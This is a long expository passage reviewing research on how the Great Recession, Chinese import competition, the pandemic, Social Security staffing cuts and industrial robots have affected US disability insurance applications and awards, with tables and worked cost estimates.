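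The smaller SSDI effect in *Trade Adjustment* does not necessarily contradict the area study. Nobody in the sample was over 49 at the start, so it leaves out people already close to the ages at which the vocational rules become more favourable. The main sample also leaves out irregular workers. The study compares manufacturing workers with each other, so it misses people in shops and other local businesses who lost work when factories cut back. The records also contain no UI payments, so they cannot show how many workers claimed UI first or how many moved from UI to SSDI.

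### How long the effects lasted

Import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that exposed places still had lower employment rates and lower income per person in 2019. Little of the long-run job loss showed up as higher unemployment. UI payments were higher in exposed places in the first half of the 2000–2019 period but showed no clear increase after 2013, as one would expect of a temporary benefit.

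Bertrand (2021), commenting on the 2021 paper in *Comments and Discussion*, noted that people had generally not left for places with better prospects in the numbers economists had expected.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Places versus People* that the number of jobs in exposed areas rose above its earlier level after 2010, although the share of adults in work stayed low. Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there accounted for almost all of the recovery. Few former manufacturing workers moved into the growing industries. Most stayed in the labour market and in the same areas as they aged, but never fully recovered their earnings. The lasting result for the typical worker was therefore lower pay, rather than a move to disability or unemployment insurance.

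### Why this shock favoured disability claims

Many of the displaced workers had done manual jobs and had little education beyond high school. Those who were also over 55 and in poor health had the best chance of qualifying for disability insurance under the vocational rules. Like other conditional applicants, they had little to lose by applying once they were out of work.

The losses were also concentrated in particular places, which made other work hard to find. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced average weekly pay outside manufacturing by about 0.8 percent. Among people who had never been to college, employment outside manufacturing fell almost as much as employment within it. A laid-off furniture worker was competing for fewer jobs at lower pay, and the factory seemed unlikely to reopen. As in the coal counties, lasting job losses gave people more reason to apply for disability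 insurance.

Autor and colleagues thought older and less educated workers probably accounted for most of the rise in SSDI, but could not test this because they lacked local SSDI figures by age or education.

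## 2007 to 2021: two recessions with opposite effects on disability claims

During the Great Recession, unemployment rose from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009, and disability claims rose with it. The Social Security Administration reports that new SSDI awards to workers increased from 822,000 in 2007 to 1,044,000 in 2010. In the spring of 2020, unemployment reached nearly 15 percent, yet disability applications fell. The two recessions differed in how long the job losses lasted and how much UI paid, and both affect whether people who lose work turn to SSDI.

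### How many claims the Great Recession caused

Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because the baby boomers were reaching ages when disability is common. *The effect of economic conditions on the disability insurance program* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2021) separates the recession's effect from such national trends by comparing states. Unemployment peaked at 14.2 percent in Michigan, for example, but stayed below 5 percent in North Dakota.

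They counted all 10.2 million SSDI applications filed between October 2006 and December 2012 by state and month, followed any appeals until September 2016, and estimated this equation:

Claims in a state and month = b × number of unemployed people + state effect + month effect + error

The state effect controls for lasting differences between states, such as population, and the month effect for anything that affected the whole country at once. The coefficient b measures how much more claims rose in the states and months where unemployment rose more. The estimate is 29 extra claims a month for every 10,000 additional unemployed people. A percentage point of national unemployment was about 1.54 million people, so each point brought 4,455 extra claims a month, an increase of 3.3 percent.

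Unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2007. Over the next five years it exceeded that level by 1.2, 4.7, 5.0, 4.3 and 3.5 points, which add up to 18.7. At 4,455 extra applications a month for each point, that makes about one million extra applications over the five years. The published estimate is 997,475, with a 95 percent range of roughly 570,000 to 1.4 million. Of these applications, 41.8 percent eventually succeeded, adding 416,454 people to SSDI, or 8.9 percent of everyone who joined between 2008 and 2012.

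The recession also brought forward about 400,000 applications that people would have made anyway. These appear as a dip in claims a few months after unemployment rose. The test looks only 14 months ahead, so it would wrongly count a claim brought forward by several years as new.

### Who the extra applicants were

The extra applicants seem to have been healthier than usual. Examiners approved 19.6 percent of them at the first decision, compared with 34.3 percent of all applicants in the period. Of those who won benefits, 53 percent did so on appeal, so earlier studies that counted only first decisions missed much of the recession's effect. Only 9 percent of the extra applicants had a condition that matched or equalled one on the federal list, while 33 percent qualified under the vocational rules. Maestas and colleagues could not rule out that examiners had become stricter.

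Age made a large difference to the outcome. The table shows the monthly effect of one extra point of unemployment.

| Age | Extra applications | Extra awards | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 1,262 | 151 | 12% |
| 40 to 49 | 785 | 177 | 23% |
| 50 to 59 | 1,778 | 1,084 | 61% |
| 60 to 64 | 631 | 447 | 71% |

The award figures for people under 50 are imprecise, but the jump at age 50 is what the vocational rules would produce. The recession led younger people to apply, but almost none of these applicants received benefits.

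### What an extra application costs

The average extra recipient was 53 and would draw SSDI for up to 13 years, since few recipients return to work. The average benefit in 2010 was $13,546 a year. If 3.1 percent of recipients die each year and future payments are discounted by 2 percent a year, 13 years of benefits are worth about $132,000 today, or about 9.7 times the annual benefit. Medicare adds nearly $100,000.

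The table divides the total costs that Maestas and colleagues estimated by the number of extra applications and extra awards.

| Cost | Total | Per extra application | Per extra award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing claims and appeals | $3.0 billion | $2,970 | $7,110 |
| SSDI cash benefits | $55.7 billion | $55,900 | $133,800 |
| Medicare | $41.6 billion | $41,700 | $100,000 |
| All three | $100.3 billion | $100,600 | $240,900 |

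Benefits came to $97.4 billion, including Medicare. About 1 percent of that amount went to awards that started two or three months early. Hearings before a judge cost $3,653 each and made up nearly half of the processing cost.

A marginal application thus costs the government about $100,000 on average, almost all of it in benefits for the four in ten applicants who succeed. Altindag and colleagues use the same estimates, without processing costs, to value applications averted by industrial robots at about $97,000 each. The figure would differ for other groups of applicants. People under 40, for instance, rarely won benefits but could draw them for decades if they did. The figure also leaves out SSI, Medicaid and payments to recipients' children, and it assumes that the extra recipients cost Medicare as much as the average enrollee.

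### Do people apply when unemployment benefits run out?

If people used SSDI as a continuation of UI, SSDI claims should rise when UI benefits run out. The Great Recession made it possible to check this because workers who lost their jobs at about the same time could run out of UI many months apart. UI normally lasted 26 weeks, but federal extensions raised the limit to as much as 99 weeks, depending on the state and the date.

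*Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance in the Great Recession* (Mueller, Rothstein and von Wachter, 2016) begins with a model in which some laid-off workers search for a job while UI lasts and apply for SSDI when it ends. Longer UI gives these workers more time to find a job. With illustrative numbers, extending UI from 26 to 52 weeks in the model halves the number of people who run out of benefits and cuts SSDI applications by about a quarter.

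Because UI extensions had just begun, fewer than half as many people as usual ran out of UI during most of 2009. SSDI applications still rose by about 20 percent in the first half of that year. Mueller and colleagues compared states month by month from 2004 to 2012, and their results imply that halving the number of people who run out of UI would reduce SSDI applications by at most 0.25 percent.

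They also looked at weekly applications just before and after each extension. Across all extensions, applications dipped by around 2.5 percent. But the dip disappeared when they left out extensions that came soon after an earlier one. Those extensions should have had no immediate effect, because recipients still had benefits left.

Any effect too small for the state comparison to detect would save too little on SSDI to cover the cost of extending UI. Mueller and colleagues put the cost of an SSDI award at about $300,000 and a week of UI at $300, so giving 1,000 people four more weeks of UI would cost $1.2 million, as much as four awards. To prevent four awards, the extension would have to delay about 67 applications, because only about 60 percent of them would have succeeded and only a tenth of the applicants would find work in the extra month. The state comparison rules out more than about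 one delayed application.

This evidence has two weaknesses. No agency counted how many people ran out of UI, so Mueller and colleagues estimated the number, and errors in that estimate would make the effect look smaller. A rough count from payment records moved only about a quarter as much as their estimate did. If the results understate the effect by a factor of four, the upper limit rises from a quarter of 1 percent to about 1 percent, which is still small. They also assumed that people would apply for disability insurance within three months before or after losing UI, so the results would miss someone who lived on savings for six months and then applied.

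### How few SSDI recipients had drawn UI

The link may be weak because the two programmes serve mostly different people. In household surveys from 2005 to 2013, only 28 percent of new SSDI recipients had worked or looked for work in the previous calendar year, and 3 percent had received UI. About 61 percent already reported a disability that limited their work.

These figures probably understate the overlap for people who lose a job and win benefits on appeal. The laid-off packer, for example, draws UI in 2026 and receives his first SSDI payment in late 2028, so survey questions about the previous year would miss both his job and his UI. More than half of the awards caused by the Great Recession came on appeal, and many of those recipients would have waited as long as he did.

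Rutledge (2011), in *The Impact of Unemployment Insurance Extensions on Disability Insurance Application and Allowance*, found some substitution between UI and SSDI. In survey data linked to Social Security records, jobless people were less likely to apply for SSDI during a UI extension and more likely to apply in the month their benefits ended. State approval rates rose after a new extension, which suggests that the people who waited to apply were healthier. In his simulation, savings on SSDI and Medicare offset about half the cost of a 13-week extension. He also cites Stephan Lindner's finding that people with higher UI benefits were less likely to apply for disability benefits.

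Some people may well wait for UI to end before applying for disability insurance, but too few to change the national total. That would reconcile the two patterns of applications but not the two estimates of savings. Mueller and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the total because they used the full count of applications rather than a survey. People on extended UI also have to keep looking for work, so they may be fitter or more hopeful than people whose benefits have ended.

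### How a recession raises claims without UI running out

A recession makes job search less worthwhile from the first day of unemployment. Vacancies are scarce, pay in the next job is lower, and employers have less reason to adapt a job for someone with a bad back. A conditional applicant with poor job prospects and strong medical evidence may apply for disability insurance at once, however many weeks of UI remain. Maestas and colleagues estimate that most of the extra claims came in the same month as the rise in unemployment or the month after.

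Other workers don't qualify for UI because their earnings were too low or too irregular. SSDI eligibility depends on a longer work record, so some of them are still covered for disability. Examiners may also consider a weak job market when they judge whether someone could work, although the rules require them to ignore whether employers are hiring.

### Moves into sickness insurance in Europe

In several European countries, moves from UI to other benefits do rise sharply when UI ends. *Moving between Welfare Payments. The Case of Sickness Insurance for the Unemployed* (Henningsen, 2006) found that moves into sickness insurance in Norway rose by about 50 percent as UI was about to run out.

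*Sick or Unemployed?* (Koning and Prudon, 2025) studied about a million Dutch workers who began drawing UI between 2013 and 2015. Dutch workers earn roughly one month of UI for each year of employment, so people unemployed for the same length of time could have different amounts left. Those about to run out of UI were 30 percent more likely to move to sickness insurance.

Under Dutch rules, a worker who delays a sickness claim until the last week of UI can gain up to 13 weeks of payments. If people with mild health problems were using up UI before claiming sickness benefits, those who switched at the last moment should have been healthier than those who switched earlier. Koning and Prudon found that their health was similar. About 8.2 percent of late switchers were in mental health treatment, compared with 7.1 percent of people who switched two months earlier.

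Koning and Prudon conclude that many late switchers had been ill for some time without claiming. These workers probably learned about sickness insurance from a letter that the Dutch benefits agency sends two months before UI ends. IZA World of Labor's *Sick or unemployed?* (2025) recommends clearer information and closer monitoring so that such workers get help sooner.

The Dutch rush does not imply a similar one in the United States. Dutch workers lose the right to claim sickness insurance when their UI ends, while an American with a steady work record keeps SSDI coverage for about five years after leaving work. Dutch sickness insurance also replaces 70 percent of pay, the same share that UI pays after its first three months. Workers can claim it without a doctor's certificate, and the agency initially accepts most claims. SSDI applicants face a five-month waiting period, and about two in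 three are denied at the first decision.

About 2 percent of people on UI in the Netherlands apply for long-term disability insurance each year, around five times the rate among employees. This is more relevant to the American case than the previous Dutch figure. Ill health and job loss are linked in the Netherlands too, well before UI runs out.

### The pandemic

Unemployment averaged 8.1 percent in 2020, up from 3.7 percent in 2019. At the Great Recession's rate of 4,455 extra applications a month for each percentage point of unemployment, that rise would have added about 235,000 SSDI applications over the year. Instead, applications fell by almost a tenth, from about 2.0 million to 1.8 million. They had already been falling by about 4 percent a year since 2010, so nearly half of the drop continued an existing trend, but it is harder to explain why the expected increase did not occur.

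UI was far more generous in 2020 than in 2008. From April to July 2020, the federal government added $600 a week to every UI payment. The packer would have received $946 a week, 37 percent more than his wage and two and a half times his SSDI benefit. Congress also extended UI to self-employed people and others whom the normal rules exclude, and many states stopped requiring claimants to look for work. Someone in poor health could therefore draw UI without searching for a job, and had much less reason to apply for SSDI.

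If these payments had been deterring many people from applying, applications should have surged when the payments ended. The $600 supplement stopped in July 2020, and the remaining federal programmes expired in September 2021, or a few months earlier in about half the states. Applications stayed at about 1.8 million in 2021. But employers were hiring again by then, so the payments may still have deterred some people.

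The Social Security Administration also closed its field offices to most visitors from March 2020 until April 2022. Applicants for SSDI could still file online or by telephone, but people with little education or poor internet access often need help with the forms. Koning and Prudon note that a study of earlier office closures by Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that extra obstacles mainly deterred people with less severe conditions. Many of the additional applicants in the Great Recession had such conditions. The pandemic also made it harder to see a doctor and gather medical evidence.

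The recovery was also much faster. Unemployment was below 7 percent by the end of 2020, whereas after the financial crisis it stayed above 8 percent for more than three years. About 18 million of the 23 million people unemployed in April 2020 described their layoff as temporary. As in the Appalachian coal counties, people who expected their jobs back had little reason to start an SSDI claim.

The quick recovery was probably the most important explanation, because it removed the need for a long-term benefit. Generous UI helped people get by until jobs returned. The office closures may account for more of the missing claims among people who had been out of work for longer and needed help to apply. All three affected the whole country at about the same time, so their effects are hard to measure separately.

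### Which programme people turned to

Even in the Great Recession, most people who lost work did not apply for disability benefits. The estimates by Maestas and colleagues imply that an extra 1,000 people unemployed for a year led to about 35 SSDI applications and 14 or 15 awards. Most of the awards went to people over 50 whose health already limited what they could do.

Their chance of finding another job seems to have mattered more to these workers than how many weeks of UI they had left. Extending UI to 99 weeks did little to reduce SSDI claims while jobs were scarce. In 2020 the government paid much more in UI, but most jobs also came back soon, so we can't tell from the pandemic whether generous UI would keep people off SSDI after a permanent loss of work.

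The Great Recession also raised SSDI spending for much longer than UI spending. The recession's emergency UI programme ended in December 2013, but a 53-year-old who joined SSDI in 2010 because of the recession could still have been receiving benefits when the pandemic began.

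## Since 2010: why fewer Americans apply for disability insurance

Annual applications for SSDI have fallen by a third since 2010. The end of the Great Recession explains part of the decline, but applications dropped below their 2007 level in 2017 and kept falling. The figures below come from the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Disabled Worker Applications for Disability Benefits & Benefit Awards*, whose award counts differ slightly from those in the agency's other publications.

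| Year | Applications | Awards | Awards per 1,000 insured workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2,190,200 | 818,500 | 5.6 |
| 2010 | 2,935,800 | 1,049,300 | 7.0 |
| 2019 | 2,015,200 | 723,900 | 4.7 |
| 2022 | 1,824,300 | 543,400 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 1,930,400 | 665,700 | 4.1 |

Lower unemployment does not account for the whole decline. The unemployment rate fell from 9.6 percent in 2010 to 3.7 percent in 2019. If each percentage point of unemployment changes applications by 3.3 percent, as Maestas and colleagues estimated for the Great Recession, applications should have fallen by nearly a fifth, but they fell by 31 percent. In 2019, Social Security Administration staff still described the cause as unclear.

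### Fewer applications or fewer approvals

*Explaining the Historical Rise and Recent Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance* (Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) uses a 10 percent sample of Social Security records from 1970 to 2022. The records show each person's earnings, insured status, any application and its outcome, and when and why benefits ended. Public statistics give only totals for most of this.

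They first separated changes in the make-up of the population, such as its age and earnings, from changes in behaviour within each demographic group. Enrolment within a group depends on how many people leave SSDI and how many join, and the number who join is a product of several rates:

New awards = people not on SSDI × share eligible × application rate × award rate

Suppose 10,000 people are eligible for disability insurance. The application rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent and the share of applications approved falls from 50 to 40 percent, so new awards fall from 100 to 60. If the drop in applications is counted first, it explains 25 of the 40 lost awards, and the lower approval rate explains the other 15. If the approval rate is counted first, each explains 20. The drop in applications therefore accounts for 50 or 62.5 percent of the fall, depending on the order.

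Lower application rates account for 57 to 69 percent of the actual decline in enrolment between 2010 and 2019, and lower award rates account for 19 to 31 percent. Changes in eligibility contributed very little. Adding the low end of either range to the high end of the other gives 88 percent, which suggests that the ranges arise in the same way as in the example.

Changes in exits also contributed little. The share of recipients leaving SSDI each year did rise from 7.6 percent in 2010 to 9.8 percent in 2019, according to the Social Security Administration's *Disabled worker beneficiary statistics by calendar year, quarter, and month*, but probably because more recipients were reaching full retirement age. Deshpande and colleagues compared people within the same demographic group, so an older population would not show up as a change in exit rates.

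After 2010, applications fell most among men, especially younger men, and did not fall among older women. In the 1990s and 2000s, by contrast, women with low skills accounted for a disproportionate share of the rise in entry rates. Higher entry rates explained about 55 percent of the increase in enrolment in those decades, lower exit rates 25 percent and population changes 20 percent.

Award counts by age and sex show a similar pattern. The numbers below are calculated from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2026* (2026).

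| Group | Awards in 2010 | Awards in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 216,000 | 100,000 | −54% |
| Men 50 and over | 340,000 | 253,000 | −26% |
| Women under 50 | 202,000 | 101,000 | −50% |
| Women 50 and over | 269,000 | 225,000 | −16% |

Awards to younger women fell almost as fast as awards to younger men, partly because of a drop in award rates that was concentrated among younger women. Deshpande and colleagues attribute this drop to the retraining of administrative law judges, who hear appeals. After the retraining, which began around 2008, judges approved fewer claims, particularly for conditions that are hard to verify, such as mental illness.

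### Better jobs for less-skilled men

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that better job opportunities for less-skilled men explain 57 percent of the overall fall in applications and nearly all of the fall among men. Earnings of men with low to middling skills rose substantially between 2010 and 2019, and these men became more likely to work and less likely to apply for SSDI.

That pattern alone does not prove that better jobs reduced applications, because more men would also have been working if they had stopped applying for another reason, such as better health. The 57 percent figure comes from a separate causal analysis. NBER's summary gives neither the method nor a margin of error, so "roughly half" is safer than the exact number.

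The mix of missing applicants supports their conclusion. Applications fell disproportionately among people with moderate to severe conditions who had worked recently. The extra applicants during the Great Recession seem to have been healthier than usual, so their return to work does not fully explain the decline. Many of the missing applicants were probably conditional applicants who kept their jobs.

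Fewer applications explain only part of the fall in enrolment, so better jobs explain less than 57 percent of that fall. Multiplying the two estimates gives about 32 to 39 percent, if the people who didn't apply would have won benefits as often as other applicants. They might have won them more often, given how serious their conditions were.

The availability of jobs therefore still affects disability claims, which can fall when work is plentiful as well as rise when it is scarce. The Appalachian coal boom also reduced claims, on a smaller scale. The total number of jobs lost to AI is therefore a poor guide to the number of disability claims. If AI replaced office workers while demand for drivers, builders and warehouse staff stayed strong, applications from less-skilled men could remain low. If AI reduced demand for those men's work, the decline in applications since 2010 could reverse.

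### Other explanations for the decline

Deshpande and colleagues found evidence against the idea that stricter judges, in addition to making fewer awards, discouraged people from applying by convincing them that they had little chance on appeal. The groups affected by stricter judges were also mostly different from the groups whose applications fell.

Researchers found that improvements in health, the opioid crisis and wider access to other benefits, including Medicaid, explained relatively little of the fall in applications. Population ageing tended to raise applications, because more people reached the ages at which disability claims are common.

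The Social Security Administration's actuaries give a somewhat different list of factors in *The Long-Range Disability Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026): the strong economy, changes in the nature of work, greater availability of health care, and greater flexibility from employers in accommodating workers with impairments. They don't estimate how much each factor contributed. Deshpande and colleagues' results cast doubt on the health care explanation, at least for Medicaid, but more accommodating employers would fit with better job opportunities.

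It is unclear how long the decline in applications will last. At a 2023 discussion set up by the Social Security Advisory Board, which advises the government on the programme, panellists thought that changes in occupations and accommodations had permanently reduced applications. The programme's trustees are more cautious, and assume that, after adjusting for age and sex, 4.6 of every 1,000 insured workers not already on SSDI will join it each year in the long run, compared with an average of 3.6 from 2016 to 2025.

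Industrial robots are another possible influence, which *Automation and SSDI Applications* examines, though studies disagree about whether robots raise or lower claims.

### When an office closes

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Social Security Disability Insurance Shrinking Even Faster Than Expected* suggested that budget cuts contributed to the decline by leading the Social Security Administration to close field offices and let a backlog of appeals build up. Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) found that field office closures reduced disability applications in the surrounding area by 10 percent and the number of recipients by 16 percent.

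The larger fall in recipients suggests that many of the people who gave up would have qualified. Suppose 1,000 people near an office apply each year and 400 win benefits. After the office closes, 900 apply and 336 win. The 100 missing applicants account for the 64 missing awards, so 64 percent of them would have been approved, compared with 40 percent of all applicants before the closure. This assumes that the closure did not change the outcome for people who still applied. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

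These local effects are compatible with the finding that closures explain little of the national decline. Even if offices had closed near a tenth of the population, a 10 percent drop in applications there would have reduced the national total by only 1 percent.

Deshpande reports that crowding at neighbouring offices seems to have deterred applicants more than longer journeys or a lack of information did. Cutting staff could therefore deter applicants even if every office stays open.

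### Staff cuts and online service since 2025

The Social Security Administration's staff fell by about 12 percent in a year, from 59,058 in 2024 to 51,825 in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels*, 2026). The agency also closed six of its ten regional offices, moved more services online and put automated systems on its phone lines (Savin, Freitag and Borus, *Social Security unraveling*, 2026). In March 2025 it announced that people could no longer apply by phone, then reversed the decision a month later. The formal eligibility rules stayed the same.

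Savin and colleagues interviewed 52 lawyers, social workers and other advocates at 32 nonprofits that help people claim disability benefits. The advocates described long waits on the phone, calls that went to the wrong office, and field offices that turned people away for not having an appointment. Homeless people and people with memory problems found it especially hard to apply online. The interviews show how applicants can get stuck, but they can't be used to estimate how many do, because people who seek out an advocate probably have harder cases than most.

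Savin and colleagues also cite an analysis of state data by the Urban Institute, a nonpartisan research centre, which found 7 percent fewer disability claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Their full report, *In the Last Year, It's Gotten a Lot Worse*, adds that the institute found an increase in denials.

National SSDI figures show a smaller fall. Workers filed 972,237 applications in the first half of 2025, 3.6 percent fewer than a year earlier, and the number that reached state examiners fell by 5.6 percent. The Urban Institute's figure may be higher because state agencies also decide SSI claims, and SSI applicants are poorer and more likely to need help with the forms.

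The fall in SSDI applications reversed in the second half of 2025, when they were about 3 percent higher than a year earlier. This left the total for the year almost unchanged. Some of the fall and rise may be due to the Social Security Administration counting applications by the week, because some periods contain an extra week, which adds nearly 4 percent to a half-year total.

The Social Security Administration says that its service has improved. In September 2025 it told Axios that fewer claims were pending and that people were getting decisions faster (*Trump's Social Security shakeup is hurting the disabled and poor, advocates say*, 2025). Axios also noted that no hard data supported the advocates' accounts. Two months later, the agency said that the backlog of initial claims had fallen from more than 1.26 million in June 2024 to 865,000, and that the average decision took 209 days,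 down from 240 in January (Social Security Administration, 2025).

Fewer applications explain only a small part of the drop in the backlog. State examiners received about 37,000 fewer SSDI claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, while the backlog, which also includes SSI claims, fell by almost 400,000 between June 2024 and November 2025. Most of the reduction must have come from examiners deciding more claims than they received.

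Some of the delay may have moved to appeals. The number of people waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026). More denials at the first stage would have this effect. But the agency's figures in *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) show that the average wait for a hearing was 72 days shorter than in fiscal year 2024. They also put the backlog of initial claims at 911,000, well below the 2024 level but up from under 830,000 earlier in 2026.

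So far, the staff cuts have not caused a sustained national fall in SSDI applications. The cuts may still have deterred some people from applying while other causes pushed applications up, which would make applications a less reliable sign of job losses.

The most recent count points to a small increase. In *SSDI in Freefall* (2026), Jon Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, reports 498,499 SSDI applications in the first quarter of 2026, 4 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025 but less than 1 percent more than in that quarter of 2024.

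Between 2022 and 2025, awards rose by 23 percent and applications by 6 percent. Gelman suggests that awards rose faster because the agency was deciding claims that had been waiting since the pandemic. Regardless of any displacement by AI, the agency's actuaries expect the rate of new awards to keep rising to a temporary peak in 2029, as some of the people who would normally have received awards in recent years receive them later.

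## Industrial robots, 1993 to 2016: two studies that point in opposite directions

Industrial robots are the closest precedent for AI in research on disability claims, because they also take over tasks that people were paid to do. The two main studies of their effect on claims have opposite results. Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026) report in *Robots and Non-Participation* that robots pushed American workers out of the labour force between 1993 and 2014 and that some of them went onto disability insurance. Altindag and colleagues found that robots reduced SSDI applications between 2004 and 2016. Much of the difference seems to come from timing, because robots were associated with job losses in the earlier years and, on some estimates, with job gains after about 2010.

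### Robots and jobs before 2007

Both studies follow the method of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). In this research, an industrial robot is a programmable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without an operator, which excludes cranes and conveyor belts.

Robots displace workers from the tasks they take over, but they also make production cheaper, which raises demand for workers in the tasks that robots can't do. To find out which effect was larger, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a shift-share design like the one in the research on Chinese imports.

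Suppose an industry goes from 20 to 72 robots per 1,000 workers while its output grows by 10 percent. Two of the 52 extra robots match the growth in output, which leaves 50. A place's exposure is then 5 robots per 1,000 workers if that industry provides 10 percent of its jobs, or 0.5 if it provides 1 percent. To exclude causes specific to the United States, the researchers predicted each industry's US robot use from its robot use in Europe.

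The United States gained about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007. In the average commuting zone, the increase reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs, including jobs in shops and other businesses that depended on factory workers' spending. The national loss was smaller, about 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and higher profits.

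### Where the displaced workers went

Di Giacomo and Lerch studied what happened to people who stopped working and looking for work. They estimate that each additional robot caused four people to leave the labour force. An early draft, Lerch's *Robots and Nonparticipation in the US*, put the number at two.

The fullest account is a chapter of a doctoral thesis by Lerch (2023), *The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets*. It combines robot counts with census data on people aged 25 to 64 in 722 commuting zones. An increase of 0.491 robots per 1,000 workers raised the share of people outside the labour force by 0.192 percentage points, or 0.39 points (about four people in every 1,000) for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. The whole effect came from men. Women also lost jobs, but their labour force participation did not clearly change.

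The table shows how the men who left the labour force supported themselves or spent their time. Each share is a separate estimate, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

| Main destination or source of support | Share of men who left |
|---|---|
| Early retirement, on Social Security or a pension | 39.3% |
| Income of a partner, parent or other household member | 25.1% |
| Probably savings, after earning wages in the past year | 14.3% |
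| Disability benefits | 10.5% |
| College | 7.7% |
| None of these | 4.7% |

These shares seem to have changed little in later drafts. *Automation and Disability* (Vu and Yin, 2026) quotes an early retirement share of 39.1 percent from a 2024 version.

For every 100 robots, about 400 people left the labour force and 42 of them went onto disability benefits. That share is slightly lower than after the rise in Chinese imports, when SSDI gained about 15 recipients for every 100 people who left the labour force. For each man on disability benefits, nearly four retired early and nearly four more relied on relatives or savings.

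The disability share is probably too low. Census data on Social Security income doesn't separate disability benefits from retirement benefits. Lerch counted recipients under 62 as disabled because they were too young for a Social Security retirement benefit. Recipients aged 62 to 64 could be on either, so some of those counted as early retirees may have been on SSDI.

Men without a college degree accounted for about 90 percent of the exits. White men aged 35 to 44 who left most often went onto disability benefits, which explained about a third of the exits among white men aged 35 to 54 without a degree. Black, Hispanic and other minority men accounted for almost half of all exits, but SSDI explained a smaller share of theirs. More of them relied on relatives, and some received SSI.

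Hardly any men under 35 went onto disability benefits. White graduates in this age group often went back to college, usually for a further degree. In a 2023 companion article, Di Giacomo and Lerch found a much larger effect on education, with four extra college enrolments per robot, mostly at community colleges. That figure also includes women, students under 25 and people who worked or looked for work while studying.

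The exits came with signs of worse health. Among white people without a job, the share who could not afford a doctor when they needed one rose by 1.5 percentage points for each additional 0.5 robots per 1,000 workers, and the share with lasting physical health problems rose by 1 point. Long hospital stays involving mental disorders also became more common among both white and minority patients. People who still had jobs did not report worse health.

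These results could mean that losing a job, and often health insurance with it, made people ill. They could also mean that employers laid off people in poor health first, which would make the jobless population look sicker even if nobody's health had changed. Lerch also could not rule out that some men used SSDI as a form of permanent unemployment insurance.

Neither robot study measured how many people claimed UI. People on UI normally count as part of the labour force, so they do not appear in the table. Lerch notes that Acemoglu and Restrepo found higher spending on Social Security, Trade Adjustment Assistance and UI in places with more robots. Displaced workers therefore probably used both disability insurance and UI.

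### Fewer applications in places with more robots

Altindag and colleagues used confidential counts of SSDI applications in 557 commuting zones. The Social Security Administration withholds the counts for places with very few applications, which are mostly rural. They estimated this equation:

Change in application rate = a + b × change in robots per 1,000 workers + local characteristics + regional effect + error

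The application rate is the number of SSDI applications per working-age resident, and the changes cover 2004 to 2016. The local characteristics include age, education, industries, unemployment in 2004, competition from Chinese imports, and how long the Social Security Administration took to process claims. The regional effect removes differences between broad parts of the country, such as New England and the Pacific states.

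The estimate of b is −8.2, so each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to 8.2 fewer applications a year per 100,000 residents. The 95 percent range is 2.7 to 13.7 fewer. The drop was largest among people aged 55 to 64, at 13.4 per 100,000 people that age. Men accounted for about two-thirds of the total drop.

Over the same period, the share of people in work rose by 0.1 percentage points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, and by 0.28 points among those aged 55 to 64. This age group had both the largest gain in employment and the largest fall in applications, as one would expect if people with health problems were keeping their jobs instead of applying.

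The estimate of $3.4 billion a year in avoided benefits follows in four steps:

1. The average commuting zone gained 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers. Multiplying by 8.2 gives 19 fewer applications per 100,000 residents.

2. About 191 million people of working age lived in the 557 zones. Applying the average to all of them gives about 36,000 fewer applications a year. Adding up the effect zone by zone, as the researchers did, gives about 35,000.

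3. At about $97,600 per application, the Great Recession estimate without processing costs, 35,000 applications come to $3.4 billion.

4. The zones gained about 203,000 robots, so the saving is about $17,000 for each robot.

The $3.4 billion saving is the present value of benefits the government would have paid over many years. Sampling error alone gives a range of $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. The calculation also assumes that the missing applicants would have had the same ages and chances of winning benefits as the extra applicants in the Great Recession. If they would instead have been 60 years old with a 30 percent chance of winning benefits, the saving drops to $1.2 billion.

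Robots explain little of the national decline in applications. In another version of the estimate, each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced applications by about 0.75 percent. At that rate, 2.32 more robots per 1,000 workers would have reduced applications by 1.7 percent, compared with a national fall of 31 percent between 2010 and 2019.

Altindag and colleagues suggest that robots might be one reason for the better job opportunities that Deshpande and colleagues found among less-skilled men, but the details do not fit well. Nationally, applications did not fall among older women, yet women aged 55 to 64 had the largest estimated response to robots, at 16.7 fewer applications per 100,000. When Altindag and colleagues left out the recession years, the estimate for these women grew to 26.9 fewer applications, while the estimate for men the same age shrank almost to zero. Few women in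 their late fifties work in the heavy jobs that robots usually take over, so a direct effect on factory workers is unlikely to explain the large response among women.

### The fall came after 2013

The result depends heavily on the years compared. Between 2004 and 2013, each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 5 more applications per 100,000 residents, although this estimate is only borderline significant. Every comparison ending in 2015 or later shows a clear fall in applications.

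Subtracting one estimate from another gives the effect on applications in each period, which the table compares with the researchers' estimates for employment. Each figure is the effect of one additional robot per 1,000 workers, based on each area's total increase in robots from 2004 to 2016.

| Period | Change in share of people in work | Change in annual applications per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
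| 2004 to 2007 | −0.19 points | +7.6 |
| 2007 to 2013 | +0.09 points | −2.6 |
| 2013 to 2016 | +0.20 points | −13.2 |
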